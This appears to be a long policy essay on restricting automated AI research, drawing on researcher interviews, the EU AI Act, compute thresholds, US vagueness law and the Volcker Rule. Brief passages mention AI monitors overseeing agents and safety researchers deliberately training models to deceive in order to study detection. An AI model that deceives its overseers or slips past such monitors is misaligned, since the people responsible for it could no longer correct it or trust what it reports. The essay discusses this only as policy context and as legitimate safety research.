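For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about the dangers of automated research and what to do about them. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. The team invited 182 people, whom it found through publications, conference workshops and personal contacts. Of the 25 who agreed, seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

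According to the paper's summary, 20 of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues, using the paper's chart of how concerned each participant was, count 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Both counts are majorities, but the sample is small and not random. One author classified most of the answers without a second person checking them, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the interviews for the charts.

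The researchers were divided on red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. Even supporters saw difficulties. A forecaster at a nonprofit described the central one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with runaway progress, while "autonomous self-improvement" is close to the real worry but hard to measure. One participant pointed out that any AI involves some compiler optimization, in which software automatically makes other software more efficient. This makes it hard to identify where self-improvement begins.

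They also worried about enforcement and timing. A researcher at a frontier developer expected verifying companies' compliance to be "a nightmare". Another thought that AI might reach a near-term threshold, such as automated research, without much happening, in which case a ban would only have prevented useful progress. A third warned that a red line drawn too late would be useless. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly describes proxies.

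Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often saying so without being asked directly. They suggested measures such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research.

These interviews predate most of the automation that Anthropic measured in 2026, so the participants might now be more worried. But the difficulty of drawing a concrete red line doesn't depend on when the interviews took place. Field and colleagues found that it troubled people who had thought about the subject for years, which suggests that better drafting alone won't remove it.

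### Why safety research needs an exemption, and why it is hard to police

Safety researchers need access to the newest models. To find out whether a model deceives its overseers, they have to run it and often change it. Developers also rely on AI to monitor their agents, so a rule that confined safety teams to older models would leave weaker models monitoring stronger agents. If a waiting period had no exemption for safety research, the company might know little more about its new model at the end than at the start.

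The exemption is hard to police because safety work and capabilities work can look identical. In 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a set of models trained with human feedback. Safety researchers had helped develop this technique to make AI follow people's intentions. Human raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same technique then helped turn language models into popular products. An official who exempted this work as safety research would have been right about its purpose but would also have allowed a major commercial advance.

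An exemption for work whose only purpose is safety would not cover the safety monitor in the example, because the company also uses it to improve the next model. If safety need only be the main purpose, the company could describe a great deal of ordinary research as safety work, and an inspector would need internal messages and research plans to contradict it.

A test based on effects avoids questions about motive. But nobody knows the effect of research in advance, and useful safety work often makes a model more reliable and therefore more capable.

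Another option is to restrict how the company uses the results. The monitor could watch agents from the first day, but the company couldn't use its results to train the next model until the waiting period ended. An inspector could check this in the company's training records without deciding what anybody intended. The restriction would do little harm over 60 days, but it would be harmful as a permanent rule because training safer models is much of the point of safety research. This seems the most practical exemption for a waiting period, although researchers could still remember an idea from a safety project and use it in a capabilities project.

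### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has research exemptions that are hard to apply, even though legislators meant to leave science alone. One covers systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Another covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service.

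Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that the Act's exemption for science is very narrow. It covers a system that a university builds for its own research or gives to a collaborator. A system that could also be used for product research doesn't qualify, so scientists who work with companies can't easily tell whether they are still exempt. Publication may also end the exemption. Major AI conferences encourage researchers to release their code and models, but under the Act even releasing a model for free can count as putting a product on the market. A scientist who released a regulated model might then have to produce much of the documentation that the Act requires of a large company.

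The exemptions are less certain where the Act bans a system outright. The bans cover certain kinds of subliminal manipulation, social scoring and facial recognition databases, among other things, and carry fines of up to €35 million. On a broad reading, the bans don't apply to exempt research because none of the Act does. The European Commission leaned toward this reading in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which allow developers to experiment during research with techniques that would be illegal manipulation in a consumer product.

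The narrow reading starts from the wording of the bans, which cover using a system as well as selling it. Wernick and Meding interpret the science exemption as applying only to putting a system into service. The product development exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions. On this reading, a laboratory can build a manipulative system and study it internally, but it might break the law if it tries the system on the public or posts it online.

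A ban on superintelligence precursors would create a similar problem. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive so they can learn to detect deception. If the capacity to deceive humans makes a system illegal, as Roll Call's account of the Sanders–Casar bill suggests, those researchers need an exemption that clearly overrides the ban.

American drafters couldn't just copy the European wording, because its exemption for product development would cover nearly everything that a law about automated research was meant to restrict. The exemption protects most of what a company does before release, which is reasonable in a law about products. A European researcher may also lose an exemption by publishing, whereas a company under the AI Futures Project's rule would have to publish for its work to count as safety research. The European law deals with products that reach the public, while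 the compute share deals with discoveries that a company keeps secret.

### How compute thresholds age

A compute threshold is the most precise of the proxies on the day it becomes law, and it becomes less accurate every year. The main reason is that developers learn to do more with less. On the estimate that the MIRI drafters cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. A threshold that is meant to stop the same capability each year would then have to fall at the same rate:

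threshold after *t* years = starting threshold × (1/3)^*t*

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department's secretary make annual adjustments to the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. To keep up with this trend, the secretary would have to cut the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. Just before each adjustment, the threshold would be three times too high.

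Lowering the threshold makes the rule cover more people. According to the MIRI drafters' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 3.7 × 10^23 operations in about nine months. A rule that at first covered a few large companies would within three years have to cover anyone who could run 16 of these chips for that long.

If the secretary left the threshold alone, it would miss efficient new models and catch more and more ordinary ones as companies bought more chips. The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025.

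Thresholds also become outdated because models can improve in ways that the operation count doesn't measure. The Standard reports that nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the Sanders–Casar pause. That deals with later training of a large model, but a developer could still give a model below the threshold better tools, more time to think or better software to coordinate its agents. Some of the six jobs would also make the threshold less accurate, because good data filtering and well-chosen training examples let the next model reach the same ability with fewer operations.

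The EU AI Act's threshold is more flexible. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but a company can argue that its model doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold itself. This is a sensible way to decide who must do extra safety work, but it is less suitable for defining a crime, because a person should be able to tell beforehand whether an action is illegal.

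### Vague crimes and protected speech

American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness. In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. A vague law denies people fair warning and leaves police and prosecutors to decide what is illegal.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is especially relevant to bans on a capability. The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered earlier crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it would be. The Court did not object to laws in which a jury applies a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. Sanders and Casar's early summary defined superintelligence to include a system that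 somebody could easily modify to reach human level. A court applying this definition would have to imagine modifications that nobody had made. A ban on running unsupervised experiments would be safer from this objection, because the court could look at what the company did.

Other features of a law can compensate for some vagueness. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said it tolerates more vagueness in civil penalties than in criminal ones, and more in economic regulation, because businesses can study the rules and ask officials what they mean. Requiring proof of a guilty state of mind also helps. The Sanders–Casar bill does this for its prison sentences, which are for people who recklessly breach certain provisions, according to The Standard. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A fine on a frontier developer that never asked the regulator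 about a doubtful project would therefore be much easier to defend than a 20-year sentence for one of its engineers.

Courts are stricter when a vague law threatens free speech, and AI research is partly speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, a limit on training runs or on using a new model would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects experiments themselves.

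The MIRI draft's ban on publishing and teaching is much more vulnerable because it is aimed at ideas. Its defenders could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let the government forbid Americans to train foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills. But that law left people free to speak independently about the groups, whereas the MIRI ban could cover a professor's lecture. A statute limited to work like the six jobs would avoid most of this difficulty, because none of them involves telling the public anything. A duty to publish safety research would raise the separate question of how far the government may compel speech.

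### Laws that work with imprecise terms

Those who favor restrictions can reply that many successful laws began with worse definitions. The Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of American antitrust law, made it a crime to enter any contract "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this covers every contract, since a customer who agrees to buy from one shop gives up buying from another. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the act forbade only unreasonable restraints. Two years later it upheld that standard in criminal cases, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that under many laws a person's fate depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. Later decisions made some conduct, such as price-fixing among competitors, illegal without any inquiry into whether it was reasonable. Businesses now know that such conduct is forbidden, and prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for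 it.

An AI rule could follow the same plan from the start. The heaviest penalties could apply to the clearest violations of a waiting period, which would be having the new model write training examples to make its successor more capable, or having it run unsupervised capabilities experiments. The regulator could issue guidance on debugging and chip code, with civil fines for companies that ignored it, so that a mistake at the edge of the definition would lead to a fine rather than prison.

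This answers much of the objection that nobody can define the activity. But courts took 21 years to settle that antitrust law banned only unreasonable restraints of trade, and an AI regulator may not have that long. If a new generation of models arrives every few months, the methods in dispute could be obsolete before the first appeal ends. An agency can move faster, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Congress would therefore have to give the agency explicit power to define the restricted work.

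Antitrust regulators also hear from customers who pay too much and from competitors who lose business. If a developer uses a new model improperly inside the company, there may be no such victim to complain, so courts would have few cases to refine the definition with unless somebody had access to the company's records. Bank regulators had that access when they applied the Volcker Rule, but because the rule exempted market-making and hedging, they still had to distinguish permitted trades from forbidden ones that could look the same.

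## The Volcker Rule: what it took to write and police a ban on one activity

Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1979 to 1987, proposed the Volcker Rule after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. He worried that deposit insurance encourages banks to gamble, because shareholders keep the winnings while taxpayers may have to cover the losses. He wanted to ban insured banks from proprietary trading, or buying and selling securities for their own profit. They could still trade to serve clients and to hedge, or offset, risks they already had. A law that banned using a new AI model for capabilities research but allowed using it for safety research would have the same structure.

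The idea first appeared in a report by the Group of 30, a body of senior financiers that included Volcker. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2018), which defends the rule, quotes the report's warning about "unanticipated and unsustainably large losses in proprietary trading" that had endangered whole firms. The Government Accountability Office later found that, between mid-2006 and the end of 2010, the dedicated proprietary desks at the six largest American bank holding companies made a total of $15.6 billion in 13 quarters and lost $15.8 billion in the other five.

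Volcker thought proprietary trading, the activity the rule bans, was easy to recognize. *Banks as Regulated Traders*, a Federal Reserve staff study (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021), quotes him telling a Senate hearing in February 2010 that it was "like pornography, you know it when you see it". Regulators needed 41 months to write rules distinguishing it from permitted trading.

### From statute to compliance

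Congress passed the ban as section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on July 21, 2010. The Federal Reserve Board's *Volcker Rule* page lists most of the official steps that followed.

| Date | Step | Months since enactment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Four agencies propose a rule | 15 |
| February 2012 | The fifth agency proposes its version | 19 |
| December 2013 | All five agencies issue final rules | 41 |
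| June 2014 | The largest trading banks start to record data for regulators | 47 |
| July 2015 | Banks must comply with the trading ban | 60 |
| July 2017 | Extended deadline for most older fund investments | 84 |
| October 2019 | Agencies finish simplifying the trading rules | 111 |
| June 2020 | Agencies finish loosening the fund rules | 119 |
| January 2021 | Banks must follow the simplified trading rules | 125 |
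| July 2022 | Last possible deadline for funds that are hard to sell | 144 |

The final rules came out more than two years after the statutory deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Volcker Rule* (2014). This left banks about seven months to comply by July 2014, as the statute required, so the Federal Reserve Board (2013) extended the compliance date by a year on the same day it released the rules.

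Besides trading, the law restricts banks' stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds, and banks took even longer to unwind these. The Federal Reserve extended the deadline for older investments one year at a time. A bank whose contract made a fund hard to sell could ask for five more years, and so might hold the investment until 12 years after Congress acted. The details are still changing. On December 2, 2026, according to Newsroom America, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced its 2021 guidance on their investments in venture capital funds.

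Drafters who took 41 months to write an AI rule and published it in December 2026 would have started in July 2023, four months after the release of GPT-4. By the time they finished, the technology would have been different. The Volcker drafters did not face this problem, because a corporate bond worked the same way in 2013 as in 2010.

### Why the rule took so long to write

A large bank has several regulators, and Congress divided the work among five of them: the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The law required them to coordinate so that a bank wouldn't face five different bans. The CFTC's *Prohibitions and Restrictions on Proprietary Trading* (2012) appeared about four months after the other agencies' proposal. The CFTC eventually adopted the same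 text as the others, but as a formally separate rule.

John Ramsay, then the acting head of the SEC's trading division, insisted in a speech to New York lawyers that the agencies had worked well together (Ramsay, 2014, *Remarks on the Volcker Rule's Market Making Exemption*). He also mentioned a press report that bank regulators agreed to meet at the SEC only after someone promised them a fried chicken dinner, which he said he had missed.

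The public sent 18,000 comment letters. Banks feared the proposal would stop them from serving clients, while reformers wanted it stricter. Americans for Financial Reform (2012), for example, asked the agencies to ensure that the ban covered securities that banks held for longer than two months.

The main difficulty was that the exemptions depended on why a bank was trading. Ramsay pointed out that the definition of proprietary trading roughly meant trading over short periods or hedging the resulting risks, which every market maker does. A market maker is a dealer that stands ready to buy securities from clients and sell securities to them, so it has to own securities whose prices change while it holds them. An exemption for market making that was too broad would let banks continue the banned trading, while one that was too narrow would lead them to stop providing a service that investors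 need. The agencies' rules and appendices ran to almost 120 pages, preceded by roughly 950 pages of explanation.

Despite more than three years of drafting, the agencies overlooked that many smaller banks owned securities backed by bundles of other banks' debt, and that the fund restrictions appeared to forbid them. The American Bankers Association sued on December 24, 2013, two weeks after the agencies had finished the rule. On January 14, five weeks after finishing it, the agencies made their first repair by exempting some of these securities, as the legal journal CCBJ recounts.

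### One bond trade

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a manufacturer's bonds with a face value of $20 million. It calls a bank's corporate bond desk, which buys them at 99 cents on the dollar, or $19.8 million. By the end of the day, the market price has risen to 99.25 cents.

Three days later, the desk sells the bonds to an insurance company at 99.25 and makes $50,000, leaving aside interest. This is market making, since the bank found a buyer for its client's bonds and earned a small margin for doing so.

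Now suppose the desk's head trader expects the manufacturer to report good profits. The desk makes the same purchase from the pension fund, but turns away the insurance company and waits. After 45 days the price reaches 102, and the desk sells the bonds for $20.4 million, making $600,000. This looks like a bet with the bank's own money, although a lawyer for the bank could say the desk was keeping bonds in stock for other clients.

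The original rule, reprinted in CFTC (2020), banned purchases for a bank's "trading account". If a bank sold within 60 days, regulators presumed that it had bought for that account. The bank could rebut the presumption by showing that it had bought for some purpose other than short-term profit. Two further tests covered many trades whatever their purpose. One applied to positions that already counted as trading positions under bank capital rules, and the other to trades that a bank made in its business as a registered dealer.

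Both versions of the bond trade would therefore fall under the ban unless the desk qualified as a market maker. To do so, it had to satisfy several conditions:

- It routinely stood ready both to buy and to sell this type of bond, in good markets and bad.
- It designed its holdings not to exceed what clients would probably want in the near term, and had an analysis of past demand to prove it.
- It set limits on its holdings, its risks and how long it kept a security, and acted promptly when it exceeded one.
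- It did not pay its traders in a way that rewarded proprietary trading.

If clients usually bought $15 million of these and similar bonds each week, $20 million would be a little over nine days' supply, which is easy to defend. If the desk built its holding up to $200 million, it would have about three months' supply and would need a very good explanation, particularly if it kept refusing to sell. Ramsay thought that a firm that regularly built up a large holding and rarely tried to sell it, regardless of buyers' interest, would fail the test.

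A single slow sale proves little, since client demand sometimes disappears, so the agencies judged the desk's whole pattern of business rather than each trade. They also had to decide who counted as a client, because otherwise two banks could have disguised their bets by trading with each other. A rival with at least $50 billion in trading assets and liabilities did not count unless the bank documented why it should or the trade took place anonymously on an exchange.

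The agencies had first proposed a simpler test, under which market makers would have to earn their revenue mainly from fees, commissions and spreads (the gap between the price a dealer pays and the price it charges). They dropped the idea after commenters objected that many markets have no commissions and that separating the spread from other gains would be arbitrary. Stack, a lawyer who reviewed the final rule, complained that it relied instead on words like "reasonable" and "substantial", and that all five agencies would have a say in what those words meant.

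### What regulators could see

A ban alone would have told a supervisor little about the bond desk. The purchase was legal or illegal depending on something in the head trader's mind, and the bank's quarterly accounts would have mixed its profit with thousands of others. So the agencies required banks with large trading businesses to calculate seven measurements for every desk on every trading day:

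- the desk's risk limits, and how much of them it was using;
- how much it would gain or lose if interest rates, share prices or other market factors moved;
- its value-at-risk, a loss that it should exceed on fewer than one day in 100, with a second version for a financial crisis;
- where its profits and losses came from;
- how quickly it turned over its holdings;
- how long it had held them;
- how much of its trading was with customers.

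These numbers separate the two versions of the bond trade fairly well. The profit measurement splits each day's result between positions the desk opened that day and positions it already had. In both versions, the desk would report a $50,000 gain on the day of the purchase, because it paid 99 for bonds worth 99.25. The patient desk would also report a $550,000 gain on existing positions over the following weeks, and its records would show that it had held the bonds for 45 days instead of three.

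A supervisor who saw that pattern across hundreds of trades would know which trading desk to examine. The data alone couldn't show whether the desk had broken the rule, because an honest dealer in rarely traded bonds will also have old inventory and large price gains. The agencies set no thresholds for compliance and stated in the rule that the measurements were not meant to be "dispositive".

Banks with at least $50 billion in trading assets and liabilities had to begin reporting trading figures to regulators in June 2014, those with at least $25 billion in April 2016, and those with at least $10 billion at the end of 2016. From January 2015, the largest banks had to submit each month's figures within ten days of the end of the month. They had to keep the supporting records for five years so that regulators could check the figures.

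Each bank also had to run a compliance program with written policies, internal controls, training, independent testing and a manager responsible for each trading desk. At the larger banks, the chief executive had to attest in writing every year that the bank had processes reasonably designed to comply. The attestation did not cover whether the bank had made any forbidden trades, because no chief executive could know that it had made none. Having to sign gave the chief executive a personal reason to ask whether the processes existed.

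The first penalty, imposed in April 2017, almost seven years after Congress passed the ban, was for failing to meet these duties. The Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $19.7 million for not maintaining an adequate Volcker compliance program before the end of March 2016. On the same day it fined the bank $136.9 million for failures in its foreign exchange business. The Federal Reserve did not have to prove that anyone had made a forbidden trade to impose the Volcker penalty. Showing that a bank lacks a control is much easier than showing what a trader was thinking, and the same would be true of an AI developer that had failed to record what its newest model was working on.

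### The London Whale and the meaning of a hedge

While still drafting the rule, the agencies learned a lesson about hedging from a trading loss at JPMorgan. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had a London team that traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The team's positions were so large that other traders nicknamed one of its members the London Whale. The team lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

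JPMorgan had described the positions as a hedge that would pay off if a recession hurt its loans. The October 2011 proposal would have allowed banks to hedge the combined risk of a whole portfolio. Critics said that almost any bet could then qualify, because a bank with trillions of dollars in assets can always find something that a trade might offset. A Senate investigation reported in 2013 that JPMorgan had no records tying the trades to particular assets. The team had tripled its positions to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The loans had not tripled, so the increase is hard to explain as a hedge.

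The final rule still allowed banks to hedge combined positions but required much more evidence. At the time of the trade, the hedge had to reduce one or more "specific, identifiable" risks without creating a significant new one, and the bank had to analyze whether the hedge and the positions it covered really moved in opposite directions. The bank then had to keep adjusting the hedge as circumstances changed. If the bond desk held $20 million of the manufacturer's bonds, buying $20 million of insurance against default would be a hedge, but buying $100 million would mostly be a bet that the manufacturer would fail.

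The episode also shows the danger of relying on a company's measurements of itself. JPMorgan had risk limits, but its investment office exceeded them more than 330 times in four months. In January 2012 the office adopted a new value-at-risk model that cut the reported figure by about half while the actual risk grew. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan at the time, but none sat in the investment office. Reports of the kind the Volcker Rule later required could have shown the examiners the growing positions and the broken limits, provided someone had read the reports and questioned the new model.

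### What the revisions relaxed

By 2018 even supporters of the rule thought the paperwork had gone too far. Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor who had worked in the Obama Treasury when Dodd-Frank passed, called the rule "needlessly cumbersome in practice" (Fortune, 2018). She backed a proposal to simplify it because she believed the proposal preserved the core ban, but she voted against the final version the next year.

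One part of the proposal shows how hard it is to replace a test of purpose with an objective one. The agencies wanted to define trading positions by how a bank recorded them in its accounts. According to *Risk.net*'s *Regulators rethink Volcker overhaul to solve accounting glitch*, bankers warned that this would cover their liquidity buffers, the safe securities they hold to pay depositors in an emergency. The agencies had intended the change to soften the rule, but it might have made the rule tougher, and they abandoned it.

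The version that the agencies completed in October 2019 reversed the 60-day presumption in the purpose test. Regulators no longer presumed that a sale within 60 days was proprietary trading, and they now presumed that a position held for 60 days or more was not. The patient bond desk could therefore gain the new presumption by waiting another 15 days. The 2019 version also presumed that a market-making desk was complying if it stayed within limits that the bank itself had set to match client demand, though regulators could challenge those limits.

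The full compliance program and the chief executive's signature were now required only of banks with at least $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities, the threshold in GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime*. The agencies stopped collecting the age of a desk's holdings and several other measurements, and asked instead for the size of its positions and the volume of its trades with customers, other firms and the bank's own desks. They also considered making banks report every broken limit promptly, which one consultant quoted in *Volcker rule revisions may complicate compliance, experts warn* expected to add to the burden. They decided instead to let banks keep a record that inspectors could request.

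Sullivan & Cromwell (2019), a law firm that advises banks, told clients that the changes generally created no new duties apart from the new measurements, so many banks would gain by adopting the changes early. But one FDIC board member warned that banks could again trade recklessly with hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Business Standard. In 2020, the agencies loosened the fund restrictions, allowing banks to invest in more venture capital and lending funds, among other things.

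### Did banks take less risk?

Defenders of the Volcker Rule can point out that it changed banks' behavior before it took effect. In 2010 and 2011, Goldman Sachs closed its Principal Strategies group, JPMorgan began to shut its proprietary desks, and Morgan Stanley announced it would spin off a trading unit, which later became an independent hedge fund. A bank that expects to lose a business has good reason to exit it while its traders can still find other jobs. An activity with its own office, staff and name is also the easiest kind to ban, because nobody needs a definition to identify it.

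Keppo and Korte's *Full compliance?* used ten years of quarterly data on every American bank holding company to test whether banks stopped taking the risks or only closed the offices. It treated banks with large trading books and fund investments as the ones the rule would affect, and compared them with other banks before and after the rule was announced. The published version, *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions* (2016), found that the affected banks reduced their trading books, relative to total assets, by 2.34% more than other banks, but that their overall risk did not fall. They offset the reduction by holding riskier assets, and there was some evidence that they hedged their ordinary banking business less.

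Falato and his coauthors had better data and reached a more favorable conclusion about a narrower question. They used confidential reports of daily trading profits from 13 banks, which held about 90% of the trading assets in the American banking system, and added them up by week from January 2013 to June 2017. In simplified form, they estimated:

trading profit = β × market return + γ × (market return after April 2014) + other factors

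Here β measures how closely a bank's trading profits followed the stock market before the rule took effect in April 2014, and γ measures how much that changed afterward. A dealer that only serves clients should make about as much money in a falling market as in a rising one, so its β should be close to zero. The other factors include interest rates, credit, currencies and commodities.

Before the rule took effect, the banks made money when shares rose and lost money when shares fell. This relationship disappeared afterward. When the market fell by 2%, the rule reduced a bank's weekly trading loss by about 14% of its value-at-risk, or about $10 million at the average bank in the sample, which had a weekly value-at-risk of $73 million. The researchers estimate that the 13 banks' combined exposure to the stock market fell by $9 billion to $13 billion. The higher figure is about a quarter of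 the capital the banks had to hold against trading risk.

These figures also cast doubt on the story about closed desks. The data begin in 2013, after the best-known closures, yet the banks were still betting on the stock market, through desks that traded bonds and credit as well as those that traded shares. Closing every desk labeled "proprietary" had evidently left a good deal of proprietary risk in place.

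Falato and colleagues then separated the effect of reporting from that of the ban. Reporting was phased in, so they could compare banks that had to report with banks that were subject to the ban but did not yet have to submit the measurements. They attribute between half and two-thirds of the fall in stock market risk to the reporting requirement. Banks exempt from reporting showed no decline in this risk around June 2014, when the largest banks began to report.

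This is the most useful finding for anyone who hopes to enforce a ban without disclosure, though it is less conclusive than it looks. The sample is small, and the agencies chose which banks would report first by size rather than at random. The other banks all already gave the Federal Reserve daily profits and value-at-risk for each part of their trading book under a separate capital rule. The additional reports may have mattered because banks knew that someone would now examine the figures for signs of proprietary trading.

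Reporting also shifted some risk elsewhere. Banks that had to report took on more exposure to the dollar, and the rule exempted ordinary currency trading. Their exposure to credit risk did not change. This helps reconcile the two studies, since banks could have stopped betting on shares in their trading books while taking more risk in parts of the business that the rule did not cover.

### The cost to bond markets

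Critics expected the rule to make dealers too cautious to help clients in a crisis. If the manufacturer's bonds lose their good credit rating, many insurers and funds will want to sell at once. A dealer who buys from them may have to keep the bonds for months. The dealer's records would then look much like those of the patient desk, so the safest way to avoid a supervisor's questions is to refuse the trade.

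The economists Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou tested this by studying corporate bonds just after downgrades. They found that selling these bonds moved prices more after the rule than before. Banks under the rule had become less willing to buy, and other dealers bought more, but not enough to make up for this. The blog Money and Banking uses this result to argue that the rule reduces trading when markets need it most. It adds that a bank may have to justify any individual trade to supervisors, even though the agencies meant to judge trading desks as a whole.

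Other researchers are less sure that the Volcker Rule was to blame. New capital requirements applied to the same dealers in the same years and also made it expensive to hold bonds. Bao and his coauthors responded by examining banks that those requirements did not constrain, and found that they had also pulled back from bond trading. Several broader studies of the period after the crisis found little or no change in how easily bonds traded. Most likely, the rule made bonds harder to trade during sudden bursts of selling but had little or no effect on ordinary days.

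AI companies could become similarly cautious. A safety team that needed the newest model might avoid an experiment that was legal but hard to explain. The effect would be strongest in an emergency, when the team had the least time to write up its reasons.

### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

The Volcker Rule only had to move an activity out of insured banks. When Goldman's traders left for an investment firm, the law had achieved its purpose, because insured deposits no longer backed their trades. If researchers left a frontier developer to automate AI research at an unregulated company or in another country, the danger would remain. An AI restriction would need to cover every place where the work could happen, or at least every place with enough chips to do it.

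Violations are also easier to undo in banking. The rule required a bank that discovered a forbidden position to end the activity promptly and sell what it had bought. A developer that had used its newest model during a waiting period could stop, but its researchers would still know what they had learned from it. The regulator might have to order the company to retrain or destroy a later model, and someone would have to work out how much of that model came from the forbidden work.

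Banks also keep better evidence than AI developers do. Every trade has another party, a price and a date, and American dealers must report most corporate bond trades to a central system within minutes. Before the rule, banks already calculated each desk's profits daily to run their business. When an AI agent improves a piece of training code, nobody outside the company takes part, and the result has no market price. A developer can record which model did the work, but has no accepted unit for measuring how much that work advanced the next model. Even METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic had a wide margin of error.

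The largest difference is that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had kept teams of examiners at the biggest banks for years before Congress passed the ban. The examiners knew the trading desks and could ask a trader about a strange profit the next morning. The measurements were useful because examiners with a right of entry could use them to decide where to look. When the Volcker Rule began, the agencies could add it to examinations they already carried out. That right of entry is not permanent protection. Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Is Loosening the Rules for Big Banks* (2026) reports that President Trump's regulators had narrowed the scope of bank supervision and shrunk a Federal Reserve oversight unit by January 2026.

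No federal agency has staff inside AI developers comparable to the examiners inside banks. The embedded evaluators that Amodei has promised would come closest, but they would work at only one company, which would be admitting them voluntarily. If Congress copied the Volcker Rule for AI research, it would also have to create a staff of examiners who could tell a safety experiment from a capabilities experiment as quickly as a bank examiner can read a trading desk's books.

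## Other bans on activities: chip exports, new drugs and risky virus research

The Volcker Rule may have taken 41 months to write because of problems peculiar to banking, where five agencies had to agree and the exemptions depended on why a trader bought a bond. American rules on chip exports, drugs and virus research help test that explanation because other agencies wrote them and they define what they restrict in different ways. The chip rules use a number, the drug rules a chemical structure, and the virus research rules a predicted result.

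### Chip exports

In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips.

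Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but slower links of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it brought out the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. Both chips were legal under the rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s.

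The department revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself, and added a lower limit of 2,400 for chips that packed their computing power into a small area. The new rule also covered sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China. By November there were reports of another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the H20, with a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at raw calculation, but it could read its memory faster, which helps when a trained model generates text.

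The government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, 17 months after those reports. Three months later it told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses. In January 2026 the department agreed to consider individual applications for chips with scores below 21,000, more than four times the original limit. Officials could have lowered the threshold at any time after November 2023, so the difficulty of writing the rule explains little of this history. They disagreed about whether selling China slightly weaker chips was dangerous or would usefully keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

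Smuggling continued throughout. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range shows how little anyone could observe of the smuggling. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. The prosecutors alleged that the group had set out dummy servers to satisfy inspectors.

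### New drugs

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lists most banned drugs by chemical name, so a chemist could alter a listed molecule to make a potent drug that the law did not mention. In December 1979, people in southern California began to die after taking a powder sold as "China White". It contained alpha-methylfentanyl, a variant of the surgical painkiller fentanyl. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) banned the variant 21 months later, in September 1981, and underground chemists moved on to other variants.

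Congress responded in October 1986 with a general standard, the Analogue Act. It treats a substance sold for human consumption as illegal if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in either of the two strictest legal categories, and if its effect is also substantially similar or the seller claims that it is.

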